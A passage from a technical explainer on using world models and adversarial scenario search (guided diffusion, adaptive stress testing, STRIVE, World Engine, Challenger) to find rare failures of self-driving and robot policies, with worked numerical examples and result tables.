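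The model also predicted performance in scenes unlike those in its robot training data. The researchers edited the starting images to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle. For their best policy, the model predicted that toys would reduce performance the least, the cloth more, and a new object the most, and trials in matching real scenes showed the same order. The study used more than 1,600 real trials in total. In many of the failures with new objects, the videos showed the policy reaching for a familiar object instead. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, for example, it reached for a banana.

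There is also some evidence that a world model can still generate failures after training on successes. In *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used only successful demonstrations for their model's final training. It still generated realistic failures, such as an arm that stops short of its target or drifts away after touching it. These are selected examples, without a count of how often the model got such cases wrong, and the model had already been trained on a great deal of other robot data.

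The difference may come from the type of failure. When an arm reaches for the banana or stops short of its target, the failure follows from its path, which the world model receives as input. In several of MiraBench's cases, the path is nearly normal, and the failure depends on how hard the gripper squeezes or how an object slips. DeepMind's researchers likewise list contact, especially with small objects, as a weak point of their model. In one of their videos, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. If this explanation is right, a world model could predict one kind of failure reliably and another poorly, and an average over both would hide that.

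### Why a good ranking doesn't validate a rare failure rate

Suppose a policy really succeeds with probability s. Let a be the share of real successes that the world model turns into failures, and b the share of real failures that it turns into successes. Then

predicted success = s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b = b + s(1 − a − b)

If a and b are the same for every policy, this is a straight line in s. As long as a and b add up to less than 1, the model ranks all policies correctly and its predicted success rates correlate perfectly with the real ones, even if many individual predictions are wrong.

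If a = 0.4 and b = 0.2, the model shows 40% of real successes as failures and 20% of real failures as successes. Policies with real success rates of 50%, 70% and 90% then get predictions of 40%, 48% and 56%. The model ranks the policies correctly but underestimates all three. Low predictions therefore don't rule out optimism bias, because garbled contacts can make so many successful runs look like failures that they outnumber the failures shown as successes. Comparing overall success rates can't separate a from b. To separate them, researchers have to run the same commands in the model and on the robot and compare individual runs.

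The errors matter far more when failures are rare. With the same a and b, the predicted success rates of a policy that fails in 1 run in 1,000 and one that fails in 1 in 100,000 differ by 0.04 percentage points. A tester would need about 12 million rollouts of each policy to distinguish them reliably. In a perfect simulator, 10,000 rollouts of each would usually be enough, because the first policy would fail about ten times and the second probably wouldn't fail at all.

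DeepMind's measure of ranking errors wouldn't register such a mistake anyway. For each policy it takes the largest penalty over all the others, where

penalty(i, j) = |real success of i − real success of j| if the model orders i and j wrongly, and 0 otherwise

and then averages over the policies. This is sensible for choosing a policy that works well. But swapping the two policies in the last example would cost less than 0.001, although one of them fails a hundred times as often.

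The calculation so far has also treated b as one number for all failures. A model might predict nearly every missed grasp correctly but never show a gripper crushing a finger. If the real robot did that once in 10,000 runs, leaving it out would raise the predicted success rate by 0.01 percentage points, whereas the sampling error for 80 runs is around five percentage points. Real trials can help correct a bias in the average, but the expected number of such accidents in 1,600 trials is only 0.16.

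### Which harms optimism would hide

The DeepMind team also used its model to look for unsafe behaviour. It generated scenes and instructions for the robot's tabletop, then had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro filter them. Each scene had to contain a hazard, such as a sharp knife or a person within reach, and some ambiguity about what to do. The danger had to depend on both the image and the instruction. The researchers excluded requests that are plainly dangerous as written, like pouring bleach over an electronic device, because a separate filter could reject those without simulation. This search produced the cases of the touched hand and the scissors in the laptop, which the team later reproduced with props.

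In both cases, the robot did harm while doing what it was told, reaching for the block in one and closing the laptop in the other. A model biased towards predicting success will readily show such harms, because the task still succeeds in the dangerous video. The same optimism bias would make the model less likely to show harms that begin with a failure, such as a knife slipping from a weak grip above someone's hand.

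So the search was good evidence that the model can expose the first kind of harm, but little evidence about the second. Researchers could test the second kind with a foam knife and a dummy hand. They would weaken the grip by different amounts, run each version on the real robot, and count how many of the actual drops the world model predicts. They would also need to count the drops it predicts when the real gripper holds on, since a model that always predicted a drop would get a perfect score on the first count.

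## Steering a generator toward hazardous scenes

Testers who want to see a knife slip or a child run out can steer the generator towards the event instead of waiting for ordinary sampling to produce it. Describing the scene gives them the loosest control. They can also fix the path that another road user takes. Guidance gives the tightest control, because a program measures how dangerous the unfinished scene is and pushes it towards more danger at every sampling step. With any of these methods, how often a hazard appears in the output depends on the tester's choices rather than on how often it happens in reality.

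### Describing the scene

When a user conditions the model on a description c, such as "a tornado ahead", it samples a scene x from p(x | c) instead of p(x). *GAIA-2* (2025), the technical report on a driving model from the British company Wayve, describes structured conditions that let a user request both common and rare scenes.

What a text prompt can control depends on the captions in the training data. For *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, an image-captioning program described the scenery, weather, driving and traffic in ten-second stretches of video. But even if a model could generate a scene from the prompt "a child steps out from behind a van", the prompt wouldn't specify when she does so. She might appear when the car is 40 metres away or after it has passed, and neither clip would test the brakes.

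The tester can also edit the first frame, but the edit may contradict the model's other inputs. When the researchers inserted an unusual object into OmniDreams' first frame, the map had no box for it, and the video often had artefacts and inconsistent motion. They trained another version with the boxes of moving objects removed at random, so that it learned to infer from the frames where an unlisted object would go.

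Yang and colleagues added simulated bad driving to ReSim's training data because conditioning can't make a model generate something it never learned. Without such examples, a model prompted for a crash may produce only a near miss or a street with ominous lighting.

### Prescribing the paths

The tester can set the timing by drawing the child's path, as with the moving boxes in OmniDreams. Waymo describes similar control over road layout, traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users in its world model.

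This precision makes it easy to set an impossible test. At 30 km/h a car needs more than four metres to stop, even if it brakes hard at once. If the tester makes the child step out four metres ahead, no policy can avoid her by braking, so a collision doesn't show whether the brakes or the policy are any good. Useful tests make the child step out when the car is further away, or begin early enough to show whether the policy slowed the car before it reached the van.

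A prescribed path also doesn't change in response to what the car does. A real driver who starts to cut in may give up when the other car doesn't yield, but a moving box continues along its line. Dobler (2026) reports that, in *BirdDreams*, NVIDIA and the Korean university KAIST have shown a world model in which traffic reacts to the car's manoeuvres. Another solution is to prescribe only where a road user should end up and let a traffic model generate the route.

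### Adding a danger score to each step

With guidance, the tester writes a function J(x) that gives dangerous scenes a higher value. A common choice is the negative of the time to collision, which is how long two road users would take to collide if both kept their current speed and direction.

At each denoising step, the network's prediction supplies a direction that makes the scene more probable. In symbols this is ∇ log p(x), the gradient of the log-probability, which statisticians call the score. The program adds the direction in which danger rises fastest, multiplied by a strength λ:

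new x = x + η · [∇ log p(x) + λ · ∇J(x)] + fresh noise

Here η is the size of the step, and p is the distribution of scenes at the current noise level.

Suppose a scene is described only by x, the time to collision when another car merges in front. In ordinary traffic, x is normally distributed with a mean of 5 seconds and a standard deviation of 1 second, so the model's gradient is 5 − x. If the unfinished scene has x = 4, this gradient is +1, which pushes x back towards 5. The danger score J = −x has gradient −1, and with λ = 3 it contributes −3. The total is −2, so the step shortens the time to collision. The two gradients cancel at x = 2, and the finished samples scatter around that value. Half of the guided samples have a time to collision of 2 seconds or less, compared with only about 1 in 740 merges in ordinary traffic.

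The same reasoning works for any smooth J. The gradient of log[p(x) · exp(λJ(x))] is exactly the sum in the brackets above, so the program samples from

q(x) = p(x) · exp(λJ(x)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is called a tilted distribution. Classifier-free guidance, described earlier, has the same form, with the prompt in the role of J.

### How strong should the guidance be?

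A scene might have three possible outcomes. Usually nothing dangerous happens, and J is 0. In 1% of cases, a pedestrian steps out close to the car, and J is 1. Once in a million samples, the model makes an error in which a pedestrian slides into the car at 60 km/h, and J is 2 because the time to collision is even shorter.

| λ | Nothing dangerous | Pedestrian steps out | Sliding pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
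| 0 | 99% | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 93% | 7% | 0.005% |
| 4 | 64% | 35% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 19% | 78% | 3% |
| 8 | 2% | 75% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 31% | 69% |

Raising λ favors both the 1% event and the error, but it favors the error more because the error's J is higher. Beyond a λ of about 7, stronger guidance produces fewer realistic hazards. A real sampler can also fail because large pushes take the unfinished scene into regions unlike anything in training, where the network's predictions become unreliable.

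Realism terms counter this by subtracting a penalty from the scores of implausible scenes. If the penalty for the scene with the sliding pedestrian is 1.5 points, its total score falls from 2 to 0.5, and at λ = 10 more than 99% of the samples show the pedestrian stepping out normally.

A realism term can also remove real dangers. *World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes three such adjustments for generated traffic. At each denoising step, the program pushes overlapping vehicles apart, smooths abrupt acceleration, and pulls vehicles back towards their lane if they have strayed too far from it. These adjustments make the traffic tidier, but they would also act against real hazards such as two other cars colliding, a driver slamming on the brakes or a car mounting the kerb.

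The percentages in the table also show why the frequency of hazards in guided output means nothing. Between λ = 4 and λ = 6 the pedestrian's share more than doubles, although the street is the same. With J and λ known, one could try to divide the factor exp(λJ) out again, as importance sampling does. But real guidance follows the tilted distribution only roughly. For an unfinished scene x_t, the exact push is the gradient of

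log E[exp(λJ(x₀)) | x_t]

an average over all the finished scenes x₀ that x_t could still become. Computing that at every step is expensive, so programs usually make one estimate of the finished scene and evaluate J on that.

The shortcut is inaccurate for rare events. If the unfinished scene has a 1% chance of becoming one in which the pedestrian steps out, then at λ = 6 the exact expression is ln(0.99 + 0.01 · e⁶), or about 1.6. The shortcut uses a single estimate, which is a blend that is 99% empty street. If J of that blend is 0.01, the shortcut gives 0.06. The guidance is therefore much too weak early on, when the program could still change who is in the scene, and takes effect mostly later, when it can only adjust how they move.

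### From obeying traffic rules to causing collisions

Researchers first used this kind of guidance to make simulated traffic follow rules. *Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Guided Latent Diffusion Model* (2025) traces the work back to CTG, the controllable traffic generator of Zhong and colleagues. CTG guides a diffusion model with formulas in signal temporal logic, a language for rules such as "always stay below the speed limit". MotionDiffuser uses cost functions to impose physical constraints. DiffScene and Safe-Sim later used objectives that favour dangerous situations instead, and Safe-Sim can produce a chosen type of collision.

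*Data-driven Diffusion Models for Enhancing Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Traffic Simulations* (2024) added three more guidance functions that steer the generator toward near-collision behaviour such as tailgating, speeding and overtaking. In *LD-Scene* (2025), a language model writes the function from a user's request, and a second program tests and corrects the code. The user doesn't have to write code, but someone still has to think of the hazard before it can be requested.

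A guide steers only toward dangers that its score measures. Time to collision usually assumes that everyone continues at constant velocity. A child standing still behind the van isn't on course to meet the car, so moving her slightly closer to the road doesn't change J, and the gradient doesn't push her there. The guide is more likely to bring an oncoming car closer, since that car already has a finite time to collision. Black ice, a broken traffic light and a mattress about to fall off a roof don't affect J until they change somebody's path.

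A score that is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise would cover more causes, but it is flat almost everywhere, so it can't guide the sampler. Developers use distances and times instead, so guided scenes tend to contain the kinds of conflict that those measures describe well.

### Floods, elephants and mattresses

The best-known examples of steering are demonstrations. In February 2026, Waymo presented its world model with camera and lidar output for scenes that included a car-sized tumbleweed, a lion, and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. Engineers can also use the model to change the route of a recorded drive, for instance to see whether the car could safely have gone ahead where it yielded. NVIDIA presented OmniDreams with videos of a mattress on a car roof and of the same street by day, at night and in snow.

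Waymo published no figures on how often a prompt produces the requested hazard, how accurately the generated scenes simulate water or wind, or how its policy performs in them.

A convincing generated picture of a flood is not evidence that a car will recognise a real one. *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (具身研习社, 2026) reports that in May 2026, three months after the demonstration, Waymo recalled about 3,800 robotaxis because some could not avoid flooded stretches of road. The article warns against blaming recalls like this one simply on the world model, and nothing public shows whether Waymo had tested its cars on generated floods.

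Wayve makes stronger claims for GAIA-3, which it launched in December 2025. According to the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, the company says that simulated tests closely mirror real driving in early studies and that the rejection rate for synthetic tests has fallen fivefold. A fivefold fall could be from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%, which would mean very different things for a tester. evmagz, another trade outlet, describes the intended use as safety-critical "what-if" scenarios. Wayve is working with researchers at Warwick on whether such models can support formal safety evaluation, which suggests that the company regards the question as open.

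### Measurements on recorded scenes

NVIDIA tested OmniDreams, but not on steered hazards. In the main test of its use for evaluation, NVIDIA ran four policies through 501 recorded scenes, once in OmniDreams and once in NuRec, a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes in 3D. The policies ranked in the same order in both simulators by their rate of collisions and road departures.

Four policies can be ranked in 24 ways, so agreement by luck is unlikely. But the test was fairly easy, because three of the policies were the same driving model with four, two and one cameras, and the model would be expected to do worse with fewer. Incidents also counted only if the car was within four metres of its recorded path. The researchers treat NuRec as a good stand-in for reality near that path, which is reasonable, but the result doesn't extend to a car that has swerved farther away to avoid a generated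 obstacle such as an elephant.

A second measurement is more relevant to hazards, since an emergency often forces a car off its expected path. As cars moved further from the recorded route, NuRec's images became much less realistic, while those from OmniDreams declined less. But the measure compares the general look of generated and real video, so it can't show whether a pedestrian in the car's path moved as a real one would.

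Stanford HAI's policy brief *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging whether a world model is fit for safety-critical use.

### World Engine: training on steered traffic

The most detailed measurements come from World Engine, a system published in June 2026 by researchers at the University of Hong Kong, Huawei and other institutions. It uses generated hazards to train a driving policy in four steps.

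1. **Discover.** The researchers train a policy on recorded driving, then run it through the recordings in a simple simulator and keep the scenes where it crashes or leaves the road.
2. **Reconstruct.** They rebuild each of these scenes in 3D with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a large number of soft coloured blobs and can show it from new viewpoints.
3. **Synthesise.** A diffusion model generates new paths for the surrounding traffic.
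4. **Train.** The policy practises in the resulting scenes by reinforcement learning, with rewards for safety, progress and comfort. Ordinary recordings stay in the mix so that it doesn't forget normal driving.

"Rare" scenes here are those that were difficult for this policy, and they may not be unusual on the road. In the first step, *World Engine* found 5,340 such scenes in roughly 52,000, about one in ten.

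The third step creates danger mainly by prescribing destinations. In what the researchers call an "intent attack", the program picks a road user near the car, typically one of the closest three, and moves that road user's goal to within a metre or two of where the car was heading. The diffusion model then generates a path to that goal, which often involves cutting in. The researchers say guidance could also favour near-collisions, but they specify only three guidance terms, all of which keep traffic orderly. A final check discards scenes in which a collision is unavoidable from the start or a vehicle leaves the road.

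They tested the policy on 288 difficult scenes from recordings it hadn't trained on. A run counted as a success if the car went four seconds without colliding or leaving the road.

| Further training on | Success | Progress score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original policy) | 73.7% | 46.7 |
| Common recordings | 69.6% | 51.0 |
| Rare recordings | 73.4% | 51.9 |
| Fixed synthetic replays of rare scenes | 87.2% | 32.5 |
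| Interactive rollouts, no generated traffic | 78.0% | 56.7 |
| Full World Engine | 88.9% | 47.7 |

Failures fell from about 76 scenes to 32, far more than chance would explain. Training on real recordings of difficult scenes didn't reduce failures, so the gain came from the simulation. The test used recorded scenes with simple rule-following traffic instead of new intent attacks, which makes it less likely that the policy had just learned to recognise the attacks.

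The success rates warrant some caution because a car that hardly moves is unlikely to collide within four seconds. The policy trained on fixed replays succeeded almost as often as the full system but made 30% less progress than the original policy. The full system made as much progress as the original. However, adding generated traffic raised success by 11 points and lowered progress by 9, so some of the improvement probably came from driving more cautiously.

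### How much real driving is that worth?

Li and colleagues trained policies on between 12,000 and 103,000 recorded scenes. World Engine, starting from the policy trained on about 50,000 scenes, beat the policy trained on twice as many. On the project's website, they claim that World Engine gives the same improvement as 14 times more training data. A figure caption in the paper also gives 14, but the text puts the factor at about 10. Both factors come from extrapolating the curve of performance against training data beyond the largest dataset they tested.

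Such extrapolations are fragile. If performance rises by a fixed amount each time the data double, a factor of 10 is 3.3 doublings and a factor of 14 is 3.8, so a 13% change in the slope of the curve would turn one into the other. The curve was also flattening, so it may never reach World Engine's result, in which case no amount of ordinary data would be equivalent.

Huawei applied the method to its production driving system, whose base policy had trained on 80,000 hours of recordings. In the paper, cut-in collisions fell by 45.5% in 643 difficult cut-in tests. The website's headline describes this figure more broadly, as a reduction in simulated collisions. Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell by 15.8% in another set of difficult tests, and collisions with moving objects fell by 13.2% in about 11,000 common cases.

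One would expect this pattern if steering helps most with the dangers it describes. An intent attack is well suited to producing cut-ins, and the researchers acknowledge that their traffic model is less faithful for pedestrians and cyclists. The types of test differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

On real roads in Shanghai, the new policy drove about 200 km with no human interventions, while the original needed one. That is too little driving to show a difference, because a policy that needs an intervention every 200 km on average has a 37% chance of completing 200 km without one.

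### Starting from dangers that somebody filmed

World Engine can find only failures that appear in its recordings. Other people's video could provide more, but most dashcams face forwards, and many driving policies need several cameras. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a video model to generate the missing side and rear views. The program first estimates how the camera moved. It then projects the front camera's image into the side views, and uses earlier front-camera frames for the rear views, since the car has already driven past what is now behind it. The video model generates whatever those frames don't show.

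This approach uses no danger score, so the event can be one that nobody would have thought to describe. The generator invents whatever lies outside the original picture. If a cyclist was beside the dashcam car but out of view, the generated side view may show an empty lane, and the policy could learn to swerve into it.

There is little evidence of better driving so far. In simulated tests on unusual events, the policy Alpamayo R1 collided in 58.8% of cases before further training, in 11.1% after training on 10,000 randomly chosen recordings, and in none after training that also included rare events. The percentages imply about 18 test events, so the last drop was from two collisions to none. Most of the improvement came from the random recordings. The policy had no collisions whether the side and rear views in the added rare events were real or generated. This is encouraging for the generated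 views, but a test of about 18 events was unlikely to reveal a difference.

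## Searching for scenarios that make a system fail

A steered scene can be dangerous in general and still be easy for the policy under test. To find where a particular policy fails, a tester can run a search. A program changes the surroundings, runs the policy, measures how close it came to failing, and uses that measurement to choose the next change. The search produces an adversarial scenario, a situation optimised to make this policy fail.

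Most searches look for surroundings x that maximise something like

F(x) + β · log p(x)

Here x is everything the program may change, such as when the child steps out and how fast she walks. F(x) measures how badly the policy does on x, p(x) is the probability of x in ordinary traffic, and β sets how much plausibility counts. If β were zero, the program could put the child right in front of the bumper, while a very large β would make it return an empty street.

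Danger-score guidance balances the same two quantities, but it samples from a tilted distribution, while a search looks for the highest point. F also depends on how the policy responds, so the program has to run the policy, or a stand-in for it, on each x it tries.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing comes from aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. According to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the tests were meant to ensure that ACAS X was robust enough to replace the existing system, TCAS. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues searched ACAS X prototypes for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

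Some failure is nearly always possible, since an oncoming car can swerve into your lane at the last moment. The researchers therefore looked for the likeliest failure. Among all sequences of disturbances that end in one, they wanted the sequence that maximises

p(x₁ | s₁) · p(x₂ | s₂) · … · p(x_T | s_T)

where x_t is the disturbance at step t and s_t is the state of the simulation. In the two-aircraft tests, the disturbances were the pilots' own manoeuvres, with probabilities from a model of US radar data.

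The program treats the search as a game in which each disturbance is a move. Each move scores log p(x_t | s_t), which is close to zero for a likely disturbance and very negative for a rare one. A run that ends in failure earns a bonus R. A run that ends safely loses points in proportion to the miss distance, so the program can tell a near miss from a run that stayed far from failure. The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the product above, so the failing run with the highest total is the most likely one.

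Suppose a driving policy hits the child only if low sun dazzles the camera (1 in 10), the road is wet (1 in 10) and she steps out (1 in 10,000). The natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to −13.8. The policy also crashes if an oncoming car swerves across the road, which has a probability of 1 in 100 million and scores −18.4, so the program gives the collision with the child a higher score. An uneventful pass scores almost zero for likelihood and might lose two points for passing two metres from the van, so it would outscore both crashes if R were below 11.8.

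Every failure earns the same bonus regardless of severity, and the most likely failure may be as minor as a clipped mirror. A tester concerned with tail risk should therefore count only serious collisions as failures.

ACAS X came as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so the researchers couldn't save a run halfway and try something else from there. They controlled the simulator's random number generator instead. Each step starts from a number called a seed, and the same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same run. The program builds a tree of seed sequences and at each branch picks the seed with the highest value of

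Q + c · √(ln N / n)

where Q is the average total reward that followed this seed, N is the number of visits to the branch, n is the number of times the program has tried this seed, and c is a constant. The second term favours neglected seeds, and the program regularly adds new random ones.

The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. In a comparison on two-aircraft encounters, naive Monte Carlo found none in the same computing time. Some of the three-aircraft failures exposed a design problem. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and each received conflicting messages from the other two. They then got identical vertical instructions and flew towards each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

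The 18% isn't a collision rate, because the program chose the manoeuvres and the encounters began in positions likely to lead to trouble. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated nearly six million encounters with a later version of ACAS X, about 1.7 in 10,000 ended in a near mid-air collision.

The method can also compare two systems by running both on the same seeds and rewarding runs in which only one fails. In 2,700 encounters, Lee and colleagues found 28 near-collisions that happened with ACAS X but not with TCAS. They found 39 when they searched for the reverse. A developer could use the same method to check a monthly update to a driving policy for situations that the old version handled and the new one doesn't.

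### STRIVE: searching within a learned traffic model

STRIVE, which supplied the dangerous paths for one of the tests described earlier, searches for collisions between vehicles in street traffic. Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021) describe its three steps in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*.

1. **Learn how traffic moves.** The researchers train a model on nuScenes. From a map and two seconds of movement, it represents what each vehicle might do in the next six seconds as a short list of numbers z, called a latent code. One network gives the probability of each code, and another turns the codes into paths that a vehicle could physically drive.
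2. **Attack.** Starting from a recorded scene, the program adjusts the codes of all the surrounding vehicles until one of them hits the car under test. It adds penalties for improbable codes, for departing from the recording, and for collisions among the other vehicles. The program can't see inside the car's planner, so it fits a stand-in within the traffic model and checks it against the real planner.
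3. **Look for a way out.** The program keeps the other vehicles on their new paths and searches for a path on which the car avoids the crash. If it finds none, it discards the scenario.

Nobody chooses the attacker in advance. The program gives each vehicle a share of the attack, with most of it going to whichever vehicle comes closest to the car. The penalty for improbable behaviour by vehicle i is then

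−(1 − share of the attack on i) · log p(zᵢ)

The penalty that keeps vehicles' behavior realistic is weakest for the vehicle that causes the crash. A vehicle with 95% of the attack gets only 5% of the usual penalty. The researchers relaxed the penalty because their training data contained no collisions, and a strong penalty made collisions hard to produce.

The researchers attacked a simple rule-based planner in fewer than 500 scenes, chosen because a collision seemed possible. The planner collided in 27.4% of them, compared with 1.2% of the same scenes before the attack. The program found a way to avoid 86.8% of these collisions, so about 24% of the attacked scenes produced a usable scenario.

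They then adjusted the planner's settings using both ordinary and attacked scenes. The planner's collision rate fell from 68.6% to 51.4% on a held-out set of collision scenarios, but rose from 4.6% to 6.0% in ordinary scenes. Adding a second group of settings for dangerous moments brought the rates to 54.3% in the collision scenarios and 4.6% in ordinary scenes. Many of the remaining crashes were head-on or from behind. The planner often couldn't avoid these because it was unable to change lanes, which no adjustment of the settings could fix.

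### Crashes that nobody could avoid

Some crashes found by adversarial search are unavoidable, so they don't reveal a flaw in the policy. Researchers have tried to limit attacks in several ways. AdvSim (2021) changed the paths of nearby vehicles within physical limits and altered the simulated sensor data to match. KING (2022) used gradients through a simple model of vehicle motion to steer traffic into the car being tested. CAT (2023) trained the policy on attacks that were updated as the policy improved.

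Newer methods build avoidability into the search. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot*, train an attacking vehicle by reinforcement learning, with one score for the risk to the car and another for whether physics still allows an escape. For two cars approaching head-on, the second score starts from the braking distance

v₁²/(2a₁) + v₂²/(2a₂)

where v is speed and a is the hardest possible braking, and then allows for steering. Whenever the attacker makes a crash unavoidable, or is about to, training favours actions that restore an escape. The rest of the time it favours risk.

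At 30 km/h and with braking of 8 m/s², two cars need about 8.7 metres between them to stop in time, but the formula assumes that both react instantly. With a half-second delay they would need about 17 metres, so a crash that began with a 10-metre gap would count as avoidable even though neither car could have stopped in time. STRIVE's third step has a similar weakness, because it finds a way to avoid the crash with full knowledge of what the attacker will do.

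*SaFeR* (2026) generates traffic piece by piece, choosing dangerous moves from among those to which its traffic model assigns high probability. It uses a learned limit, instead of a formula, to stay within situations that a car can still escape. *CCFM* (2026) lets the tester specify a type of collision, then repeatedly corrects the generated actions to satisfy the constraints for that type.

These filters can also discard too many crashes. Even if a crash is unavoidable once the child steps out, the policy might have prevented it by slowing down before the van, so a filter should test whether the crash was avoidable from the start of the approach.

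### Attacks that reach the cameras

Most of these searches produce paths, which are enough to test a planner that receives the positions of other vehicles. Testing a policy that drives from camera input also requires images. *Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) searches for a path first and then generates the video, because generating video for every candidate would take too much computation.

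The program picks a vehicle in a nuScenes scene and draws a batch of possible paths for it from a diffusion model. It scores the paths, favouring near misses, then adds noise to the best ones, denoises them and scores them again. After several rounds, it keeps the highest-scoring path only if the car that recorded the scene could still drive its original path safely. A video model then generates the views from that car's six cameras.

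| Driving model | Original video | Same scenes, regenerated | Adversarial scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% |
| VAD | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% |
| SparseDrive | 0.11% | 0.16% | 1.03% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.10% | 0.16% | 1.67% |

Each percentage is the average of the rates at which planned paths hit something within their first one, two and three seconds. The middle column is a control, and it shows that generated video by itself adds few collisions. The attacks raised the collision rate to between 7 and 19 times the control's rate. In one case, a car overtook on the right and UniAD wrongly predicted that the car would turn right. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because cars in the right-hand lane usually did turn right in the training data.

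This test was open-loop, so a model that planned a bad path could not correct it a moment later. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) describes a closed-loop platform that combines adversarial traffic with generated camera images.

### Finding a robot's weak points with edited pictures

Robot policies can fail for reasons that are hard to guess. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that grasped objects in about 65% of trials under ordinary conditions. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut the success rate to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference. The paper proposes a method for predicting such effects without running the robot in the new conditions.

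The program starts with pictures from the beginning of ordinary trials. An image editor changes one factor, such as the lighting, and produces four versions of each picture. A vision-language model chooses the best version, or rejects them all if none matches the request. The program feeds the chosen picture to the policy and compares the policy's internal representation of it with its representations of the training pictures. The further the new representation is from the nearest few of these, the more unfamiliar the scene is to the policy.

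The researchers set a threshold that about 35% of ordinary pictures exceed, to match the policy's 35% failure rate. If 80 of 100 pictures with blue lighting exceed it, they predict a 20% success rate under that lighting.

Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions for two policies under 12 altered conditions, with more than 500 real trials in total. The correlations between the predicted and real rankings of the conditions were 0.8 and 0.7 for the two policies. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. Majumdar and colleagues more or less attribute these errors to noise, since they ran only about 20 trials per condition. But at a success rate of 50%, noise in the trials would produce an average error of about nine points, so the 19-point average probably includes some real prediction error.

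The predictions were still useful. The researchers collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions that looked worst for the first policy and used them to train it further. The policy's success rate in those conditions rose by a factor of two to seven, and it also improved under other lighting and background colours.

The method can't detect a change that doesn't show in the picture, such as a heavier object, and it misses problems that develop after the first frame. The Veo evaluator described earlier generates the whole episode, which let it find unsafe behaviour that the real robot then repeated. In both projects, people or a language model proposed the scenes in advance. Majumdar and colleagues suggest using several rounds, in which the program would explore conditions similar to those with the worst predictions. WorldFailBench's stepwise search already works more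 like this. It moved or turned objects until success rates changed sharply, but it ran in a conventional simulator.

### Do adversaries behave like people?

A search may find a crash that requires another driver to behave in a way no real driver would. Learned traffic models reduce this problem. Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with a simpler attack, similar to AdvSim, that changed one vehicle's acceleration and steering without a learned model of traffic. The attacking vehicles in STRIVE accelerated about half as hard (0.98 against 2.00 m/s²). The car under test could have avoided 83.5% of STRIVE's crashes, compared with 73.4% of the simpler attack's.

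A learned model's probabilities are least reliable for rare behaviour, which is what a search for failures looks for. A traffic model trained on data with no collisions can't be used to tell which of two drivers is more likely to cause one. Even a model based on a lot of data can leave out something important. Several of the ACAS X failures involved a pilot who suddenly climbed or dived towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues judged these to be even rarer than their model predicted, because real pilots get an early traffic alert, which the simulation left out. So "the most likely failure" means the most likely according to the model, and someone who knows the field should review the failures a search finds.

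### When the search finds a fault in the simulator

A search returns the highest-scoring scenario, which can be an error in the simulator. In an earlier example, a phantom pedestrian appeared in about 0.15% of rollouts, while the real rate for the child was 0.01%. If a phantom leads to a collision as often as a real child does, a search for the most likely collision will return phantoms.

*When World Models Dream Wrong* (2026) shows how vulnerable a driving world model can be to optimised inputs. The attack makes targeted changes to the map and the boxes that mark other road users, which alter the content of the video but leave the picture looking good. It succeeded in up to 55% of attempts. The attackers had full access to the model and were trying to make it fail, but a scenario search that controls the same boxes could find similar weaknesses by accident.

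The usual way to separate real failures from artefacts is to rerun each one in a different simulator or on real hardware. Suppose a search returns 100 failures, of which 30 are real. If a second simulator reproduces 90% of the real ones and 5% of the artefacts, about 30 remain, of which 27 are real. This works only if the two simulators make different mistakes. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) makes a related point about evaluation in general, that a world model's assessment is less informative if the model isn't sufficiently independent of the system being evaluated. Two world models trained on the same fleet's recordings may well produce the same artefact.

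A tester can also search the world model itself for errors before using it. In Aguilar Martín's game, 2,000 random play-throughs missed the faulty rule, but an adversarial search found it after examining 17 positions. Such a search needs a trusted reference to compare the model with, which was available for the game but isn't for a street.

Rerunning the failures that a search finds removes false alarms, but it can't recover the failures that the search missed. If the world model makes an oncoming van vanish, as Vista did, the search records a safe run, so nobody tries that scenario on the test track.

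### Why a failed search is weak evidence of safety

Lee and colleagues' search found no near-collision in 82 of 100 encounters, but they could not tell whether none was possible or the program had missed it. With more computing time, the program found near-collisions in more of the encounters, so the shorter searches had missed some.

The search method matters as much as the budget. Ruan and colleagues used KING and ScenePilot to create left-turn scenarios against CARLA's autopilot, then replayed them on seven driving systems, including the autopilot.

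| Driving system | Collisions with KING's scenarios | Collisions with ScenePilot's scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA autopilot | 9% | 11% |
| AIM-BEV | 0% | 15% |
| TransFuser | 4% | 16% |
| BehaviorAgent | 77% | 77% |
| TD3 | 20% | 57% |
| SAC | 60% | 79% |
| PPO | 96% | 88% |

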